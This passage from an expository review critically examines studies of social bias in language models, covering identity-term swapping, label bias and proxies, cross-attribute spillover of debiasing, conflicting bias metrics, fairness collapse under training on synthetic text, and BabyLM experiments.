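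With only ten jobs in each set, one unusual job can move a result by several points. Görge and colleagues also used a fixed random seed, so it isn't clear how much the figures would vary between training runs. They didn't fine-tune a model on two-sided swaps, which would have been the natural way to test their explanation.

### Group counts, labels and proxies

Swapping changes how often each group is mentioned, but other types of data bias may affect models more. In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) compared three types of bias in toxicity detection. They fine-tuned BERT and the related models ALBERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw comments labelled with the group they discussed. They then measured gaps between marginalised and other groups in false positives, true positives and how well the classifier ranked toxic comments above harmless ones.

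They use "representation bias" to mean stereotypes from pre-training, as Elsafoury and Abercrombie do. "Selection bias" (or "sample bias") is their term for the difference between groups in the share of comments that are toxic. They use "overamplification bias" for the difference in the number of comments about each group, which Görge and colleagues call "representation bias".

Removing stereotypes from the pre-trained models before fine-tuning mostly failed to make the classifiers fairer. Adding toxic comments to even out each group's share of them improved all three gaps in only two of the nine combinations of model and sensitive attribute. Swapping identity terms, so that every group appeared in the same sentences, improved all three in seven of the nine and did not reduce accuracy. Elsafoury and colleagues conclude that overamplification matters most.

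However, the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Copying every sentence for every group equalises the number of comments about each group, but it also equalises the share of those comments that are toxic and the words surrounding each group's mentions. After swapping, 10% of the comments about men and 10% of those about women were toxic. Any of these changes could have made the classifiers fairer.

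Elsafoury and colleagues also correlated the amount of each bias in the data with the gaps in the classifiers, but they had only three data points, one each for gender, race and religion. Overamplification scored 0.94, 0.97 and 1, and selection bias scored 0.027, 0.053 and 0.077 (the paper prints 0.53 for race, which must be a misprint, since it ranks race below religion). The two sets of scores have a correlation above 0.99 with each other, so nobody could tell from them which bias was responsible for the gaps.

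In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment, though not on text. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as income and credit risk, and two medical image datasets. They added known amounts of bias to the training data and left the test data unchanged. To create underrepresentation, they deleted some or all of the disadvantaged group's records. To create label bias, they changed a fraction of that group's positive labels to negative. They also varied the strength of proxies, which are features that indirectly reveal a person's group, as a first name reveals gender.

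They found that underrepresentation caused less discrimination than researchers usually assume, and that label bias combined with proxies could be far more serious. For example, suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B are all creditworthy and have identical files, but 60 of those from B are wrongly labelled as bad risks. Without a proxy, a model can't distinguish between the applicants, and it approves them all because 70% have good labels. If the files also contain a postcode that reveals the group, the model learns that only 40% of applicants with B's postcode are good risks and rejects them.

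Missing records from one group do less damage if the same rule works for both groups. For example, a model trained only on men can still be used to assess women's loan applications if income predicts repayment equally well for both.

This reasoning only partly applies to text. A rule that a classifier learns from other dialects may not work on one it has never seen, because the words are different, so underrepresentation is probably more serious for language than for loans. Text also contains many proxies, such as names, slang and topics. Wrong labels for tweets in African American English are a clear example of the combination that Ceccon and colleagues warn about, since the dialect itself acts as the proxy. Their experiment offers little guidance on unlabelled pre-training text.

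### From one sensitive attribute to another

A developer who reduces gender bias might unintentionally increase religious bias. Chand and colleagues tested this on ten models with four techniques, none of which changes the training data. Logit steering removes a bias direction from a model's internal activations in one layer, and activation patching does so in five. BiasEdit changes some of the model's parameters, and the fourth technique adds an instruction to the prompt.

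The researchers used each technique to target gender, race, religion and profession in turn, for a total of 160 experiments. After each experiment, they tested the model on all four categories with StereoSet, in which the model chooses between a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated sentence. The overall score for the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of the experiments, while scores became significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 tests on the other categories.

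The overall score, called ICAT, mixes bias with coherence, so a worse score doesn't have to mean more bias:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

LMS is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one. SS is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, and the ideal is 50. A technique that lowers SS from 60 to 55 makes the model less biased, but if it also lowers LMS from 90 to 78, the overall score, ICAT, falls from 72 to 70.2.

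The results are somewhat better when judged by the stereotype score alone. The score fell in the targeted category in 72.5% of the experiments with BiasEdit, 45% with prompts, 42.5% with activation patching and 35% with logit steering. Overall, that is still only 78 of 160 experiments, or about half. BiasEdit's lead may be partly due to its training on StereoSet examples.

Religion showed both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations when the researchers targeted something else. Chand and colleagues suggest that models store religion in close connection with gender, race and work. They also mention the small number of test items as a possible explanation. StereoSet has only 78 suitable items on religion, compared with 242 on gender and 976 on race. One changed answer on religion moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points, so large swings in both directions are to be expected.

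Changing the data could plausibly cause similar spillover. If most sentences about imams in a corpus say "he", swapping pronouns changes what a model learns about Islam as well as about gender. But Görge and colleagues fine-tuned models only on data debiased for gender and tested only for gender bias, so their results can't show whether spillover happens.

### Bias scores that disagree

An intrinsic metric measures bias in a model's word vectors or in the probabilities the model gives to sentences. An extrinsic metric measures bias in how a system treats groups when it performs a task, such as flagging toxic comments. Researchers often use intrinsic metrics because they require fewer resources, and hope that the results predict extrinsic ones.

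There is little evidence that less biased data produces a less biased model. Görge and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, in which reducing bias in embeddings had no effect on bias in applications or made it worse. They also cite 2023 work by Tokpo and colleagues, who found that interventions such as swapping often hide bias in a pre-trained model and make little difference after fine-tuning for a task.

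Elsafoury and colleagues argue that unbalanced test sets are part of the problem. When they balanced their own test set by swapping identity terms, higher bias on CrowS-Pairs consistently went with larger gaps in toxicity detection. On the original test set, they found no consistent relationship. Even on the balanced set, StereoSet gave inconsistent results, and higher bias on SEAT, a version of the Word Embedding Association Test for sentences, went with smaller gaps. With so few models and attributes, these results only hint that CrowS-Pairs may be useful.

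Their experiment also shows how much a fairness score depends on the test set. For the same RoBERTa classifier, switching to the balanced test set cut the gap in true positives between racial groups from 0.127 to 0.011, but raised the gap between religious groups from 0.030 to 0.160. Elsafoury acknowledges in *Thesis Distillation* that swapping may have looked like the best remedy partly because the test set also contained swapped sentences.

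A very bad classifier can also look fair, because a program that guesses makes mistakes at similar rates for every group. When the researchers removed bias directions after fine-tuning, many of the gaps between groups shrank almost to zero, but the classifiers were then barely better than chance at detecting toxicity.

### Repeated training on synthetic text

Metrics can give conflicting results even within a single training run. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied what happens when a model is trained on its own output, as may happen by accident when developers collect text from a web full of AI output. They first fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. They then gave the model the first 30 tokens of each biography, had it write the rest, and trained it on the result. They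 repeated this five times, each time with new text from the latest model.

| Round | Opportunity gap | SoFA | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 0.51 | 57.8% | 16.1 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 0.65 | 61.3% | 13.6 | 42.0% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 0.76 | 56.9% | 12.8 | 39.5% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 0.83 | 57.2% | 12.1 | 35.5% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 0.90 | 59.1% | 11.5 | 33.8% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 1.02 | 55.6% | 10.6 | 32.1% |

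To measure the opportunity gap, the researchers had the model choose a person's profession from two similar ones, such as nurse and physician. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession, then averaged the squared differences. SoFA measures how much the probability of a stereotypical sentence depends on the gender it mentions. Both measures of bias rose substantially, but by CrowS-Pairs the model ended slightly less biased than it began.

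Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first round fits this well, because the opportunity gap grew while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed. The later rounds fit less well, because the largest jump in the gap came in round 4, when the MMLU score had already fallen several points towards the 25% expected from guessing. The falling perplexity doesn't show that general ability held up, since the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, and a model easily predicts its own writing.

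In a variant where the model wrote whole biographies from three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5. By then the model's MMLU score was 24.6%, so this was probably another case of a failing model looking fairer.

The experiment covers one small model and only gender and occupation. It is still relevant to anyone who cleans a corpus with a language model, because rewriting a sentence adds synthetic text. One round of rewriting is much less drastic than five rounds of training, but the gap had already begun to grow after the first round of training.

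### Training small models from scratch

Fine-tuning can't show how a model would behave if it had never seen the biased text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* describes a way to test this with less computing time. It uses BabyLMs, which are models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. Training BERT takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor, while the BabyLM in these experiments took about 30.

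A small model can stand in for a larger one only if it responds to debiasing in the same way. The researchers applied several existing debiasing methods to both BERT and the BabyLM and compared the resulting changes in bias and performance. The changes in the two models had a correlation of 0.98. This figure overstates the similarity, because the researchers compared only a handful of debiasing methods and used canonical correlation, which looks for the combination of measurements that gives the closest match.

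They then changed the corpus before training. Besides deleting toxic sentences, they tried two-sided swapping of gendered terms, which made the corpus 59% larger. The model trained on the swapped corpus was clearly less biased than one trained on the original. A control model trained on a corpus with the same number of random duplicates was only slightly less biased, so the benefit came mainly from the swapping. This benefit was consistent across four random seeds. Randomly rewriting references to both gender and race reduced bias further and slightly improved performance.

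This is the best evidence here that less biased data can produce a less biased model, because the researchers trained from scratch and included controls. But BabyLMs are too limited for realistic tasks, so all the bias scores come from two intrinsic metrics, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Swapping may also suit these tests unusually well, since CrowS-Pairs compares sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention. The researchers recommend using small models to find promising remedies, then checking them on larger models.

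### Too little data, early bias or poor benchmarks

Görge and colleagues suggest several reasons why their debiased data had such inconsistent effects, including how little of it they used. They fine-tuned on 18.7 million tokens, whereas Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion, or 800,000 times as many. Yet the same amount of original text was enough to change the larger Llama's RedditBias score from −4.75 to −1.16, and the swapped text raised the share of women in stereotypically male jobs by 28 points more than the original text did. The models clearly responded to the fine-tuning data, though more of it might have helped.

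Another possible reason is that pre-training fixes biases too firmly for fine-tuning to remove. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, provide indirect evidence about this. They studied harmless preferences, such as always answering "Monarch" when asked for a random butterfly. They asked each question 30 times directly and 30 times in everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and multiplied two rates:

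depth = (share of direct answers that match the favourite) × (share of scenario answers that match it)

One model's preference for the butterfly scored 1.00 × 0.93 = 0.93, a deep bias. Its preference for 42 as a random number scored only 0.73 × 0.13 = 0.10, because that preference mostly disappeared when the wording changed.

Most deep biases seem to come from pre-training. Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish each training stage, showed a deep bias on 9.8% of 4,442 questions after pre-training and on 12.6% after all later training. The share of questions with a shallow bias rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

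Vo and colleagues then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on varied answers to just 60 questions. Deep biases fell by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, but there were fewer deep biases to begin with, so the proportional falls were almost equal, at 42% and 41%. The paper concludes from the percentage-point falls that deep biases are harder to remove. In proportion, they were more resistant only to a rewritten prompt, which removed 15% of deep biases and 23% of shallow ones.

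A preference for one butterfly isn't a social stereotype, so these figures may not apply to stereotypes. But they suggest that a small amount of fine-tuning can override a bias from pre-training if the examples directly contradict it. That fits the results for jobs. Görge and colleagues' data included new examples of female engineers, and the models changed their answers about engineers. It included no new examples of male nurses, and deleting strong stereotypes gave the models nothing to learn in their place. The choice of examples therefore explains this result better than the amount of data or the strength of pre-training.

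The benchmarks are also part of the problem. HONEST detects hurtful words, which a change of pronouns should not affect much. Averages can also hide an effect or make it appear reversed. Checked swapping reduced the difference between the 8-billion-parameter model's treatment of nurses and engineers by almost half, but the model would have seemed more biased if Görge and colleagues had pooled all 20 jobs. Assuming each set produced equally many gendered words, the female share of those words would have risen from 46% to 61%, and the score from 0.04, which is almost perfectly balanced, to 0.11.
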